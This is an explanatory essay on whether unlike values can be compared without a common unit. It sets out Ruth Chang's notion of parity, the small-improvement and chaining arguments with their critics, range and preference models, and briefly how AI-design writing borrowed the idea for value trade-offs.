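# Whether Values Can Be Compared Intuitively, and What That Means for Trade-offs in AI Design

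## What does it mean to say that values are intuitively comparable?

Intuitive comparability is the idea that people can compare options that serve different values, such as liberty and equality or privacy and usefulness, even when no common unit measures those values. It belongs to a debate in moral philosophy about whether anyone can rank unlike goods, and what a person should do when ranking fails. The phrase entered writing on artificial intelligence when Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, discussed how developers trade one value against another when they build a system. They used the phrase for a view they credited to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has worked on comparison since the 1990s. The word "intuitive" has several meanings in her work and in theirs, which need to be distinguished.

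### Values, bearers and respects

In Chang's talk *How To Make Hard Choices* (2014), a person has to choose between high-fibre bran cereal, which is healthier, and a chocolate donut, which tastes much better. Healthfulness and tastiness are values, or abstract goods. The bowl of cereal and the donut are bearers of value, particular things that have those goods to some degree. The distinction matters because, even if nobody can say whether health as such outranks pleasure as such, a fresh bowl of cereal is plainly a better breakfast than a week-old donut. Chang's *Introduction* (1997) to a volume of essays on the subject notes that philosophers in this debate usually care about the bearers, since those are what people choose between.

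"Better" is also incomplete until we say in what respect. Chang observes there that one rod can be greater than another in length or in mass, but not just greater. Likewise, one thing is better than another with respect to something, which she calls the covering consideration. The relation therefore has three places: x is better than y with respect to V. The donut is better than the cereal with respect to tastiness but worse with respect to healthfulness. The comparison becomes difficult when V is something like goodness as a breakfast, which includes both. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, allows that such a V may be nothing more than a list of everything relevant, so naming one does not assume a formula for adding up the items on the list.

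Many things that proverbially "can't be compared" can be compared once V is stated. Oranges, for example, are better than apples for preventing scurvy. For other pairs, the consideration does not apply. Nobody can compare the cereal with the number four for taste, because numbers have none. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. Nobody has to choose between them in that respect, and philosophers mostly set them aside.

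### Ranking without a unit

Things can be ranked, or put in order, without being measured, which also requires saying how far apart they are. The 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the word "incommensurable" to an example from Greek geometry. The diagonal of a square is visibly longer than its side, but it is √2 times as long, and √2 is not a ratio of whole numbers, so no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The Greeks, who had not recognised irrational numbers, could rank the two lengths but could not say exactly how much longer the diagonal was.

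Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) defines two items as incommensurable with respect to a value V when no common unit measures them in V. Measuring items means giving each one a number v(x) so that the gaps or ratios between the numbers are meaningful. For lengths, we can change only the unit, which turns v(x) into a·v(x), with a positive. For temperatures, we can also move the zero, which gives a·v(x) + b. For a mere ranking, we can use any numbers that keep the order. If someone ranks three breakfasts from worst to best as a stale donut, a fresh donut, and a fresh donut with coffee, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 50 both record that ranking, so neither set shows how much value the coffee adds.

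Two options can be compared even if no unit measures the difference between them, and choosing between such incommensurable options can be very easy. Chang, for example, doubts that there is any unit by which apple pie with whipped cream is 1.43 units more pleasurable than pie without it, but the pie with cream can clearly be more pleasurable.

Two things are incomparable with respect to V if V applies to both of them but no positive relation holds between them. Positive relations, such as "better than" or "as cruel as", describe how two things stand to each other, while negative ones, such as "not better than", only rule out a relation. If the cereal and the donut were incomparable as breakfasts, every true statement about how they compare would be negative. Chang also explains incomparability in terms of "evaluative difference". Two identical donuts have a difference of zero in tastiness,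 but incomparable things have no evaluative difference, not even zero, much as a dead thermometer gives no reading rather than a reading of zero.

Philosophers disagree about how to use "incommensurable" and "incomparable". Joseph Raz treated them as synonyms. The 2021 encyclopedia entry recommended keeping "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal scale (one with units). The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Andersson and Hsieh revised in June 2025, applies it to pairs in which neither thing is better and the two are not equally good. A stale donut and a fresh one can be incommensurable in the 2021 entry's sense but not in the Stanford entry's, because the fresh one is better. Chang's usage distinguishes the lack of a common unit from the lack of a comparative relation, and it is the more useful of the two for thinking about trade-offs.

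### The trichotomy thesis

If you compare the weights of two suitcases, either one is heavier or they weigh the same. Weights behave like real numbers, and for any real numbers a and b, exactly one of a > b, a < b and a = b is true. The trichotomy thesis says that value follows the same pattern, so if two things are comparable with respect to a value V, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. Chang thinks nearly everyone assumes this without argument. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, she says that ethics, law and economics all rest on it.

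Suppose the cereal is neither better nor worse than the donut overall, and they are not equally good either. Anyone who accepts the thesis must conclude that they are incomparable. Chang proposes instead that they may be related in a fourth way, parity, in which two things are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers dispute whether parity exists, but they can do so only if "comparable" does not simply mean "better, worse or equally good", and this is where Chang introduces the word "intuitive".

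### From an "intuitive notion" to "intuitive comparability"

If "comparable" meant "better, worse or equal" by definition, parity would be a contradiction in terms, and the dispute about it would be only about a word. Chang argues against this definition in her 2002 article by imagining a dichotomist, who recognises only two relations, better and worse. The dichotomist would conclude that two identical donuts cannot be compared, because neither is better. Everybody can see that this is a mistake and that the dichotomist has overlooked equality. Chang argues that to recognise the mistake, people must already have a notion of comparability that does not consist of a fixed list of relations.

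She calls this the "intuitive notion" of comparability. Let R be the set of all positive relations that can hold between two things. Then x and y are comparable with respect to V when at least one relation in R holds between them with respect to V. The notion doesn't specify which relations are in R, so Chang and a defender of trichotomy can understand each other's claims. The defender thinks that whenever any positive relation holds, one of the three familiar ones also holds, while Chang thinks there is a fourth basic relation.

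The dichotomist example shows less than one might hope, though enough for Chang's purpose. It makes it hard to believe that the ordinary notion of comparability contains only two relations, but it does not show that the notion has room for four. A stubborn trichotomist can reply that the dichotomist's error was precisely to leave out one of the three that belong there. The word "positive" is also somewhat loose. The current encyclopedia entry concedes that the idea of a positive value relation has no clear definition, although people are supposed to grasp it intuitively, and in 1997 Chang herself offered only "an intuitive gloss" on it. A sceptic could coin a positive-sounding word for "neither better nor worse nor equally good" and ask why that does not make the pair comparable. Chang's talk of evaluative differences partly answers this, since a new word does not create a difference where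 there was none, but people also have to grasp the idea of an evaluative difference without a definition.

In 2002 "intuitive" described a concept, but Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz later used it to name a position, "intuitive comparability". They add this position to three other accounts of why relations between values seem vague: that all valuable things can be ranked if one looks hard enough (epistemicism), that the way values relate is fuzzy (semantic indeterminism), and that values are incomparable (which they label value pluralism). On this fourth view, many human values seem incommensurable, but people can still compare them by putting evaluative differences into words. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz use the view to find dilemmas in AI development and do not claim that it is philosophically better than the other three.

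Dobbe and colleagues cite Chang's *Hard Choices* as the source of "intuitive comparability", but the phrase does not occur in that article. They also quote the article for Chang's view that people can create new reasons for themselves when the reasons they were given are on a par, which it does contain. The other sentence they quote from it, about alternatives in the same "league of value", matches the 2014 talk word for word. These discrepancies matter only because the 2019 definition also changes Chang's idea in two ways. For Chang, an evaluative difference between two items exists or doesn't, whether or not anybody can articulate it, whereas the 2019 definition makes the people doing the articulating part of the position. The 2019 definition also speaks of comparing values such as equality and liberty, while Chang is mainly concerned with the things that bear those values.

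Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, who introduced the label, soon dropped it. Their rewritten *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives almost the same gloss under the name "parity". Its new glossary defines comparability as the judgement that a system's technical capacities are similar in magnitude, relevance or stakes. This is very different from Chang's view, on which things can be comparable without being similar. A bowl of lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud, one of her examples, are not similar in tastiness, but they are comparable because the sorbet tastes better. A more recent paper, *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), also discusses her view under the name "parity".

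### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that values are intuitively comparable may be making any of three claims.

- **The concept claim:** before any theory, people have a notion of comparability that leaves open which relations count as comparing.
- **The ability claim:** people can compare options that serve unlike values by judgement, without calculating.
- **The evidence claim:** people's intuitions about cases are evidence of how the options in those cases really relate.

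Chang's 2002 article states the concept claim and relies on the evidence claim throughout, because her arguments for parity start from what seems right about careers, drinks and artists. Dobbe and colleagues need the ability claim, since their proposals ask developers and the people affected by a system to deliberate about values that no metric covers. Chang accepts a version of the ability claim too, remarking in her talk that people can compare the overall merits of two jobs, and often do. But she also writes in 2002 that balancing one respect against another is especially difficult in hard cases, so "intuitive" in her sense does not mean easy.

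Each claim can be true while another is false. A person may have the concept but lack the ability. She may understand what it would mean for the donut to be the better breakfast overall, but be unable to reach a verdict, or reach one on Monday that she no longer holds on Tuesday. Conversely, if the ordinary notion of comparability turned out to contain only the three familiar relations, the concept claim would be false, but people would still choose breakfasts as competently as before.

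Chang gives an example of how someone can have intuitive evidence about a value without being able to compare particular things by it. She imagines a philistine who knows no paintings. Once told what sort of thing paintings are, the philistine finds it plausible that some small improvements to one painting could not settle whether it is more or less beautiful than another. Chang treats this abstract intuition as support for her view of how beauty is structured, even though the philistine could not rank two actual paintings.

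Suppose a hotel cook has watched people eat breakfast for thirty years and judges very well which plate will suit which guest. His skill doesn't show that his intuitions about the cases philosophers invent are reliable. One of Chang's premises is that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different but comparable things incomparable, and most people will probably agree when they hear it. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this premise may seem plausible for the same reason as the famous bad premise that taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap. In both, a vague word would hide where the change happens. Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) raises the different worry that assuming the premise may beg the question against people who believe in incomparability. If either criticism is right, a widely shared intuition is poor evidence about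 value, though this doesn't undermine the cook's judgments about breakfast.

Likewise, either the concept claim or the evidence claim could be true without the other. Everyone has the concept of a heap, but nobody should trust an intuition about the exact grain at which a heap stops being one. And even if there is no neutral notion of comparability, intuitions might still be good evidence that the cereal is neither better than the donut, nor worse, nor equally good. The remaining dispute would only be about whether to use the word "comparable" for such a pair.

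The 2019 paper uses Chang, whose arguments for parity, if they succeed, establish that a certain relation can hold between two options, but not that a developer, or a member of the public affected by a system, can tell when it holds or can reliably weigh accuracy against privacy without a metric. Whether people can do this is largely a question about human judgement, and it needs separate evidence.

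### The banana and the donut

Dobbe and colleagues also use a breakfast to illustrate intuitive comparability, but in their example the choice is between a banana and a donut. The person choosing is on a diet, with the overarching goal of losing weight. They write that nutrition and tastiness are "objectively incommensurable but, in this context, intuitively comparable", then move directly to hard choices and parity.

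The dieter's goal supplies the covering consideration, roughly how well a breakfast serves weight loss, and the banana is better in that respect, so this is not a hard choice. The small-improvement test starts with two options, neither of which seems better, and asks whether slightly improving one makes it better than the other. If it doesn't, the original two were not equally good. In Chang's version of the breakfast, tastiness and healthfulness both matter, and neither the donut nor the cereal seems better. Adding sprinkles improves the donut, but it may still not beat the cereal, in which case the plain donut and the cereal were not equally good. The test doesn't apply to the dieter's choice because the banana is already better, and it would remain better even if the donut were made slightly smaller to save a few calories.

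Another problem is that the example is supposed to show comparison without a common measure, but when only weight loss counts, calories come close to being one. Incommensurability, like comparison, is relative to a covering consideration. Tastiness and nutrition may share no unit as contributions to a good breakfast, but a banana and a donut can still share one as contributions to weight loss, because tastiness no longer counts.

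On a more generous reading, the dieter still cares about taste, and the diet only makes nutrition matter more. The covering consideration is then something like goodness as a breakfast for a person on a diet, and the example does show someone weighing unlike values without a formula. This supports the ability claim for at least one easy case. But the verdict is still that the banana is better, which is one of the three familiar relations (better, worse and equally good), so a defender of the trichotomy thesis can accept it. Confidence in easy verdicts like this is a poor guide to cases in which both values weigh heavily and neither option is better overall.

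The diet also replaces one question with another, which the 2019 passage does not mention. Chang describes a similar move in her 1997 essay. Someone has to choose between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses, and what matters is how pleasurable the evening will be. Since she has no idea whether she will enjoy the wine glasses, she decides to go by novelty. Chang comments that this changes the choice situation, and that the choice is now justified or unjustified relative to the new one. There is often nothing wrong with that, but the person who goes on a diet has stopped asking which breakfast is better in taste and health together, so she has not discovered that the banana is. Likewise, a development team that responds to a conflict between accuracy and privacy by declaring accuracy to be the goal will be able to rank its options, but it then has to justify choosing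 that goal.

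## Can two options be comparable when neither is better and they are not equal?

Ruth Chang argues by elimination that they can. In her 2002 article, she first looks for two things that are not equally good, though neither is better. She then tries to show that the same two things are comparable. If she is right on both counts, some positive relation other than "better", "worse" or "equally good" holds between them. She also argues that such pairs are not merely borderline cases of "better", in the way that a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald", but that is a separate dispute.

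### The small-improvement argument

The best-known example comes from Joseph Raz. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either. A slightly higher salary would make the legal career better than it was, but it still wouldn't seem better than the musical one. If the two careers had been equally good, even a small raise would have made the legal career the better of the two.

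Call the legal career L, its better-paid version L+, and the musical career C. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither L nor C is better than the other.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than C.

Suppose L and C are equally good. Since L+ is better than L, it must also be better than C, which contradicts premise 3. So L and C are not equally good, and premise 1 rules out either being better. The argument uses transitivity only once, in assuming that whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. The same rule holds for weight, since a suitcase heavier than one of two equally heavy suitcases is also heavier than the other.

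Someone could try to block the argument by giving up this rule. The philosopher Nien-he Hsieh has proposed that things belong to "clumps" of value, and that everything in a clump is equally good. L, L+ and C could then share a clump, although L+ is better than L. Chang (2005) replies in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that this is no longer equality in the usual sense. Her reply seems right, because if two things have the same value, it is hard to see how a third could be better than just one of them.

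Decision theorists knew a version of the argument that concerns preferences long before Raz. According to the encyclopedia, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. This version argues against completeness, the axiom that an agent faced with any two options prefers one or is indifferent between them. Gustafsson and Espinoza object that its two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one premise removes the conflict.

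Chang applies the argument to Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems to have been the more creative. A Michelangelo who was slightly more inventive with colour and otherwise the same would have been a little more creative than the real one, but it doesn't follow that he would have been more creative than Mozart. So the real Michelangelo and Mozart were not equally creative.

One objection to premises 1 and 3 is that one of the careers may be better even though nobody can tell. Chang first answers with a case in which this is hard to believe. You taste a cup of sharp, pungent coffee and a cup of soothing jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so you are unlikely to have missed something. But people can be wrong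 about which career is better or which policy is more just.

Her second answer does not rely on judgements about particular pairs. She keeps the clarinettist's career fixed and varies only the lawyer's salary. With enough money the legal career is better than the musical one, and with little enough it is worse. Chang assumes that a single dollar cannot take a career from being worse than a very different career to being better than it. There must then be some salary s at which the legal career is neither better nor worse, since otherwise a single dollar would at some point take it from worse to better. If the careers were equally good at s, the legal career would be better at s plus fifty cents and worse at s minus fifty cents. Those salaries are one dollar apart, so this would contradict Chang's assumption. At s, therefore, the legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one,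 and the two are not equally good.

The proof is valid, but vague words make assumptions like the one about the dollar plausible. Chang concedes that someone who thinks "better" is vague could say it is indeterminate which career is better at salaries around s.

### The chain of sculptors

Raz concluded that the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers are incomparable, as anyone who accepts the trichotomy thesis must. Chang intends her second argument, the chaining argument, to show that this conclusion is premature.

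Ruth Chang imagines Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. She then imagines a long series of sculptors between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the next in one aspect of creativity. Her main premise is that such a small difference cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he is comparable with the next sculptor in the series, and so on up to Michelangelo.

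Elson numbers the sculptors from S₀, who is Talentlessi, to Sₙ, who is Michelangelo, which makes the structure easy to see:

1. Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less, nor equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with S₀.
3. There is a series S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ in which neighbours differ only slightly and in only one respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with that sculptor's neighbours.
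5. So Mozart is comparable with Sₙ, who is Michelangelo.

The small-improvement argument supports line 1, and line 5 follows from lines 2 to 4. Together, lines 1 and 5 contradict the trichotomy thesis, because they imply that Mozart and Michelangelo stand in a positive relation other than better than, worse than or equal to. Chang calls this relation parity.

Chang relies on the small steps because she thinks it too controversial to assume that comparability is transitive. That assumption would let her argue in one step that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, because Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi with Michelangelo.

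Chang acknowledges that in some series, a change that starts out in one respect brings in a new value. If a lawyer's salary rises little by little from the median US income to the average income of the richest one per cent of households, at some point the lawyer joins the upper class, and that may matter to how good the career is. The steps then differ in more than one respect. Chang suggests using two shorter series instead, one in which the legal career gets better and one in which the rival career gets worse, until the improved legal career is clearly better than the worsened rival. In any case, she needs the argument to work for only one pair.

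The more important limit is that Chang applies her premise only to cases in which people compare things by balancing one respect against another. Other kinds of comparison can violate it. Suppose nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, but we accept the Pareto rule, under which one state of affairs is better than another if at least one of us is better off in it and neither is worse off. With your well-being listed first and mine second, the states (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, because you do better in one and I do better in the other. But if your well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). A small change in one respect has made the states comparable, which Chang's premise rules out.

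### Can a small difference end comparability?

This restriction leaves her argument open to an objection. In *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, Boot (2008) considers two careers. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, and career B scores 5 and 10. To show that they are comparable, Chang would start with career C, a worse version of A that scores 1 and 5. C is certainly worse than B, but we can see this without weighing salary against environment because C is worse in both respects. If C's salary rises one point at a time, C becomes the better-paid job once its score passes 5, and we then have to weigh the two respects for the first time. Someone who believes that A and B are incomparable denies that this weighing can be done, so they can accept that C, at its starting salary, is comparable with B. Boot suspects that Chang's original example has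 the same flaw, because Talentlessi seems to be worse than Mozart in every respect of creativity.

The series might start with a career that already pays a few cents more than B but has a much worse environment, and that career is still clearly worse than B. Boot replies that we judge it worse by ignoring the few cents, and that we can't ignore the difference once it has grown into a substantial sum. He calls the inference from the trivial case to the substantial one the "insignificant amount fallacy".

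Suppose, then, that the pay is significantly better but the environment is so much worse that choosing this career would be irrational. Boot doubts that such cases exist. If they do, his answer is that reason settles the choice in those cases but not between A and B, and several philosophers regard an unsettled choice as a sign of incomparability. Chang cannot use her premise against them without assuming what they deny. This answer is harder for Boot to defend than his others. If a larger gain in environment can outweigh a real gain in salary, the two can be weighed at least sometimes, and he has to explain why they cannot be weighed when the gains are closer in size. He suggests that a very large difference can make a small one insignificant, even if nobody could trade off differences closer in size. This is a possible view, but Chang can fairly ask where in the series it stops applying.

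Elson's criticism explains why that question is so hard to answer. Someone with £1 is not rich, and giving a person who is not rich another £1 never seems to make them rich. Repeating that step leads to the false conclusion that a millionaire isn't rich. Philosophers call such an argument a sorites. The chaining argument has the same form, with "comparable with Mozart" in place of "not rich". Chang replies that many good arguments have this form too. Zero is a natural number, and if n is a natural number then so is n + 1, so every number we reach in this way is a natural number. The form is harmless when the word is not vague, and "comparable" does not seem to be vague, because things are not more or less comparable. But she isn't sure that this settles the matter, so she relies mostly on her argument that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

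Elson grants her that case but points out that vagueness could enter elsewhere. Mozart could be definitely comparable with Talentlessi and definitely incomparable with Michelangelo, with a blurred boundary somewhere between the two sculptors, just as a millionaire is definitely rich even though the boundary of "rich" is blurred. A blurred boundary would also explain why Chang's premise seems obvious even if it is false. If the boundary is instead sharp, Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series and incomparable with the next. To accept Chang's premise is then just to deny that such a boundary exists, and the series of sculptors adds nothing to that denial.

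Elson does not claim to have refuted parity. The argument about the rich man must be flawed because its conclusion is plainly false. But the claim that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable is not plainly false, so Elson's analogy shows only that the argument for it may be fallacious.

In *Parity and Comparability*, Andersson adds that Chang's premise leaves very little room for incomparability. Chang does allow for it in comparisons governed by something like the Pareto rule, and she says we have to decide separately for each hard case whether her argument applies. But someone who thinks careers are incomparable thinks they resemble the Pareto comparisons, at least when each career is much better in some respect.

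In the case for parity, the small-improvement argument gives good reason to deny that the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers are equally good, but the chaining argument is much less likely to persuade anyone who doubts that they are comparable. Chang offers a simpler consideration in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*. Mozart and Michelangelo are both creative geniuses, and it is unclear why two people in the same neighbourhood of creativity could not be compared. This does not prove that they are comparable, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say that no positive relation holds between them.

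### What parity is taken to be

So far parity is defined only by elimination. Chang also describes it directly, by asking whether the evaluative difference between two things favours one of them and whether it has any size.

| How two things are related | Does the difference favour one? | Does it have any size? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |
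| Incomparable | There is no difference | There is no difference |

Parity is the puzzling case because it involves a difference that has a size but no direction. In an early essay, Chang compared it to distance: London is 345 air miles from Glasgow, not 345 northerly air miles. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the comparison seriously flawed. Distance belongs to a pair of cities, and no city is "distancier" than another, whereas goodness belongs to each thing separately. If we compare something that each city has separately, such as how far north it lies, Glasgow has more of it than London, so the difference has a direction again. Carlson adds that if things on a par differ in the kind of value they have rather than the amount, this sounds more like incomparability than like a new way of being comparable.

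The logic of parity is clear, even if Chang's description of it may be obscure. Parity is symmetric, so if the lawyer's career (L) is on a par with the clarinettist's (C), then C is on a par with L. It is irreflexive, so nothing is on a par with itself, since everything is exactly as good as itself. It is also not transitive, since L is on a par with C, and C is on a par with L+, but L is not on a par with L+, because L+ is better.

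Carlson notes that parity is not transitive because it is symmetric and irreflexive. If a is on a par with b, then by symmetry b is on a par with a. If parity were transitive, a would then be on a par with itself, which irreflexivity rules out. Three different options can still all be on a par with one another, as three very different careers may be.

Carlson then tries to define parity using only "better than". He calls c "almost better" than b if c is not better than b, but either everything better than c is better than b, or everything worse than b is worse than c. Roughly, a and b are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third thing is better than one of them and almost better than the other. A mirror-image clause covers third things that are worse. Suppose we raise the lawyer's salary until any kind of further improvement to the career would make it better than the clarinettist's.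 This well-paid legal career is better than the original one and almost better than the musical one, so the original two careers are on a par.

Carlson's definition does not cover every pair in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Take the states (10, 9) and (9, 10) again, and suppose that well-being has no upper or lower limit. We can raise your score in the first state to 50, but (50, 9) is not almost better than (9, 10), because (51, 9) is better than (50, 9) and still not better than (9, 10). By Carlson's definition, (10, 9) and (9, 10) are not on a par, which agrees with Chang's view that they are incomparable.

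For careers, however, the definition does not settle the dispute. A defender of incomparability can agree that a big enough salary would make the legal career better than the musical one, and even that some salary is only just too low to do so, but still insist that the two are incomparable at the original salary. Carlson can prove from fairly modest assumptions that any two things on a par satisfy his definition. To prove the converse, he has to assume that any two things that satisfy it are comparable, which he supports with a stronger form of the chaining argument. He acknowledges that the case for parity may be considerably weaker if the chaining argument fails.

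### Parity and imprecise equality

The philosopher Derek Parfit had a similar idea. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, judges must award a literary prize to one of two poets or a novelist. The second poet is slightly better than the first, and the first poet is neither better nor worse than the novelist. The second poet may still not be better than the novelist. Parfit took this to mean that the first poet and the novelist are only roughly equally good, or imprecisely equally good, as he later wrote.

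Parfit mainly argued against the belief that differences in value are like distances along a line. One painful ordeal can be exactly twice as bad as another if the pain is equally intense and lasts twice as long. But when two ordeals differ greatly in both intensity and length, he thought, there is no exact truth about how much worse one of them is. Chang agrees. Achieving a lifetime goal improves someone's life much more than a gourmet meal does, but no unit of well-being measures the difference.

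Chang and Parfit disagree about how many basic relations there are. Chang reports that in conversation Parfit sometimes counted six: precisely better, worse and equal, and imprecisely better, worse and equal. She thinks he saw the imprecise relations as versions of the familiar three, though she admits that her evidence is mostly circumstantial. That description fits imprecisely better and imprecisely worse. If the goal is imprecisely better than the meal, for example, then it is better. But imprecise equality is not a kind of equality, because equality is transitive and the novelist can be imprecisely equal to both poets even though one poet is better than the other. Chang argues that making equality less exact would not make it intransitive. She concludes that imprecise equality is a fourth basic relation, and suggests calling it parity to avoid confusion. If she is right, people who accept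 Parfit's example have already given up the trichotomy thesis, whatever they call the relation.

A smaller disagreement is over whether things that differ greatly in kind can be precisely equal. Parfit thought they could not. Chang asks us to imagine someone who equally enjoys coffee with a splash of whiskey and coffee with chocolate essence. If enjoyment comes only in coarse grades, any improvement big enough to raise one drink's grade would also make it the more enjoyable of the two. So two very different options can be equally good, and we need the small-improvement test to find out whether they are.

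### Why a range of values does not work

We could also make sense of parity by treating a thing's value as a range of numbers. The lawyer's career might be worth anything from 3 to 8 and the clarinettist's anything from 2 to 7. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed a model of this kind, in which one thing is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. If the ranges overlap, neither is better and they are not equal.

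Chang's 2005 article shows that this rule cannot be right. Everything's range overlaps with itself, so on Gert's rule nothing would be as good as itself. The rule also fails the small-improvement test. An improved legal career would be better than the original, whose range is 3 to 8, only if its own range started above 8. That range would also lie entirely above the clarinettist's, which ends at 7, so any improvement to the legal career, however small, would make it better than the musical one.

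Chang then argues that only one rule for comparing ranges leaves room for parity, given some plausible assumptions, such as that "better than" is transitive and that only identical ranges count as equally good. Under this rule, one thing is better than another if both ends of its range are at least as high and the ranges are not identical. Two things are on a par if one range lies strictly inside the other, as 4 to 6 lies inside 2 to 8.

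Under this rule, if three things are all on a par with one another, their ranges must nest, for example 1 to 9, 2 to 8 and 3 to 7. Anything better than both the widest and the narrowest must reach at least 9 and start no lower than 3, so it is also better than the one in the middle. Chang doubts that all such trios behave like this. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. A mixture of apple and orange may be better than either of its ingredients but not better than pineapple, which tastes rather different. Likewise, each of the other two mixtures may be better than its ingredients but not better than the juice it leaves out. No ranges can represent all these judgements under this rule. She concludes that no reasonable model based on ranges can capture parity or incomparability, since the same pattern is possible for both.

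The mathematics here is more certain than the judgments about taste, so someone could keep the ranges by holding that any mixture better than two of the juices must also be better than the third. But it would be strange if tastes had to follow this pattern, and the only reason to think they must would be a wish to keep the model.

### When it is permissible to prefer either

In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) represents parity with whole rankings instead of ranges. He builds on Gert's idea that claims about value are claims about which preferences are rational. One thing is better than another if people who know both are rationally required to prefer it. Two things are equally good if indifference is rationally required, and on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

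On this analysis, parity needs no mysterious kind of difference. A rational person may rank the lawyer's career (L) above or below the clarinettist's (C). They must rank the better-paid legal career (L+) above L, but may still rank C above both. L and L+ are then each on a par with C, although L+ is better than L, as in the small-improvement argument.

The juices fit as well, and three permissible rankings are enough. One drinker ranks the two mixtures that contain pineapple highest, then pure pineapple, then the apple and orange mixture, then pure apple and pure orange. The second and third drinkers favour apple and orange in the same way. All three prefer every mixture to each of its ingredients, so the mixtures are better than their ingredients. But each drinker prefers their favourite pure juice to the mixture without it, so no mixture is better than the juice it leaves out.

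Rabinowicz and Chang draw different lessons about decision theory. Chang wrote in 2002 that parity would show that people can have attitudes towards two options other than preferring X, preferring Y or being indifferent. Rabinowicz can describe parity using only those three attitudes, because the new element in his account is that reason permits opposite preferences. He also allows for gaps, in which a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent, and these let him distinguish incomparability from parity. Chang had objected that Gert's own definitions could not make this distinction, since it may also be no mistake to choose either of two incomparable things.

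Rabinowicz's model depends on a particular theory of value, in which "better" means "what reason requires us to prefer". Preferring something then cannot mean judging it better, or the definition would be circular, so Rabinowicz treats preferences as dispositions to choose. Chang rejects the whole approach because she thinks that how two things compare and how to respond to them rationally are separate questions. In *Value relations revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) concedes that his original model faces a number of objections, and he tries to meet them by reinterpreting what a preference is.

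Rabinowicz's model shows that parity is a coherent idea, but not that any two careers or artists are actually on a par. He says that he is not defending Chang's arguments for that, and he notes that the chaining argument is open to the objection that it is just a sorites. The model also gives no reason to accept Chang's view that better, worse, equally good and on a par are the only possible relations. Carlson counts fourteen mutually exclusive relations in an earlier version of Rabinowicz's account, not including incomparability.

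## Could there be a hidden ranking, a vague one or none at all?

Parity is only one explanation of why neither the lawyer's career nor the clarinettist's seems better, and why a small raise for the lawyer doesn't change that. Three other explanations don't require a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equally good. One career may be better, or they may be equally good, though nobody knows which. It may be indeterminate which of these is true, because "better" is vague. Or there may be no positive relation between the careers. Suppose the legal career (L) pays $100,000 a year and its improved version (L+) pays $101,000, while the clarinettist's career (C) is the same in both comparisons.

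### A ranking that nobody can see

When someone lifts two suitcases that weigh 20.0 and 20.3 kilograms, neither feels heavier, and adding a coin to the lighter one doesn't make it feel heavier than the other. Someone who trusted these impressions could use the small-improvement argument to conclude that neither suitcase is heavier and that they don't weigh the same, even though one is in fact heavier. Similarly, L may be a slightly worse career than C, by more than an extra $1,000 a year can make up for, and nobody notices because a career affects a life in more ways than anyone can survey.

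In *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, Forrester defends epistemicism about value for every case. This is the claim that goods appear incommensurable only because we don't know how they compare. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that, on this view, more knowledge might allow us to rank the careers and even measure the gap between them, although we may never get it.

Forrester argues that epistemicists have to accept less unexplained structure in value than their rivals do, and that only epistemicists can adequately explain some facts about where apparent incommensurability occurs. The point about structure has some force, because anyone who thinks that L can't be ranked against C, but can be ranked against the career of a clarinettist who never finds work, should be able to say why the ranking stops where it does. But epistemicists also have to explain what makes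 one exact exchange rate between salary and a more satisfying working life correct. That is hard to do if nobody can say, even in principle, what would settle the rate, whereas we know what would settle which suitcase is heavier. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation of Chang's coffee and tea case, since the drinker is the authority on which tastes better to her.

Donald Regan defended full comparability in 1997 for a different reason. The 2021 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits him with "strong commensurability", the thesis that the same value can be used to rank the options in every conflict, whereas a weaker thesis allows a different value each time. As Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) note in *The case for comparability*, his argument appeals to the requirements of practical reason. Roughly, someone who chooses C over L for a reason needs a reason that favours C over L.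 If the careers were incomparable, she could have no such reason, and she could not explain, even to herself, why she had chosen C rather than L.

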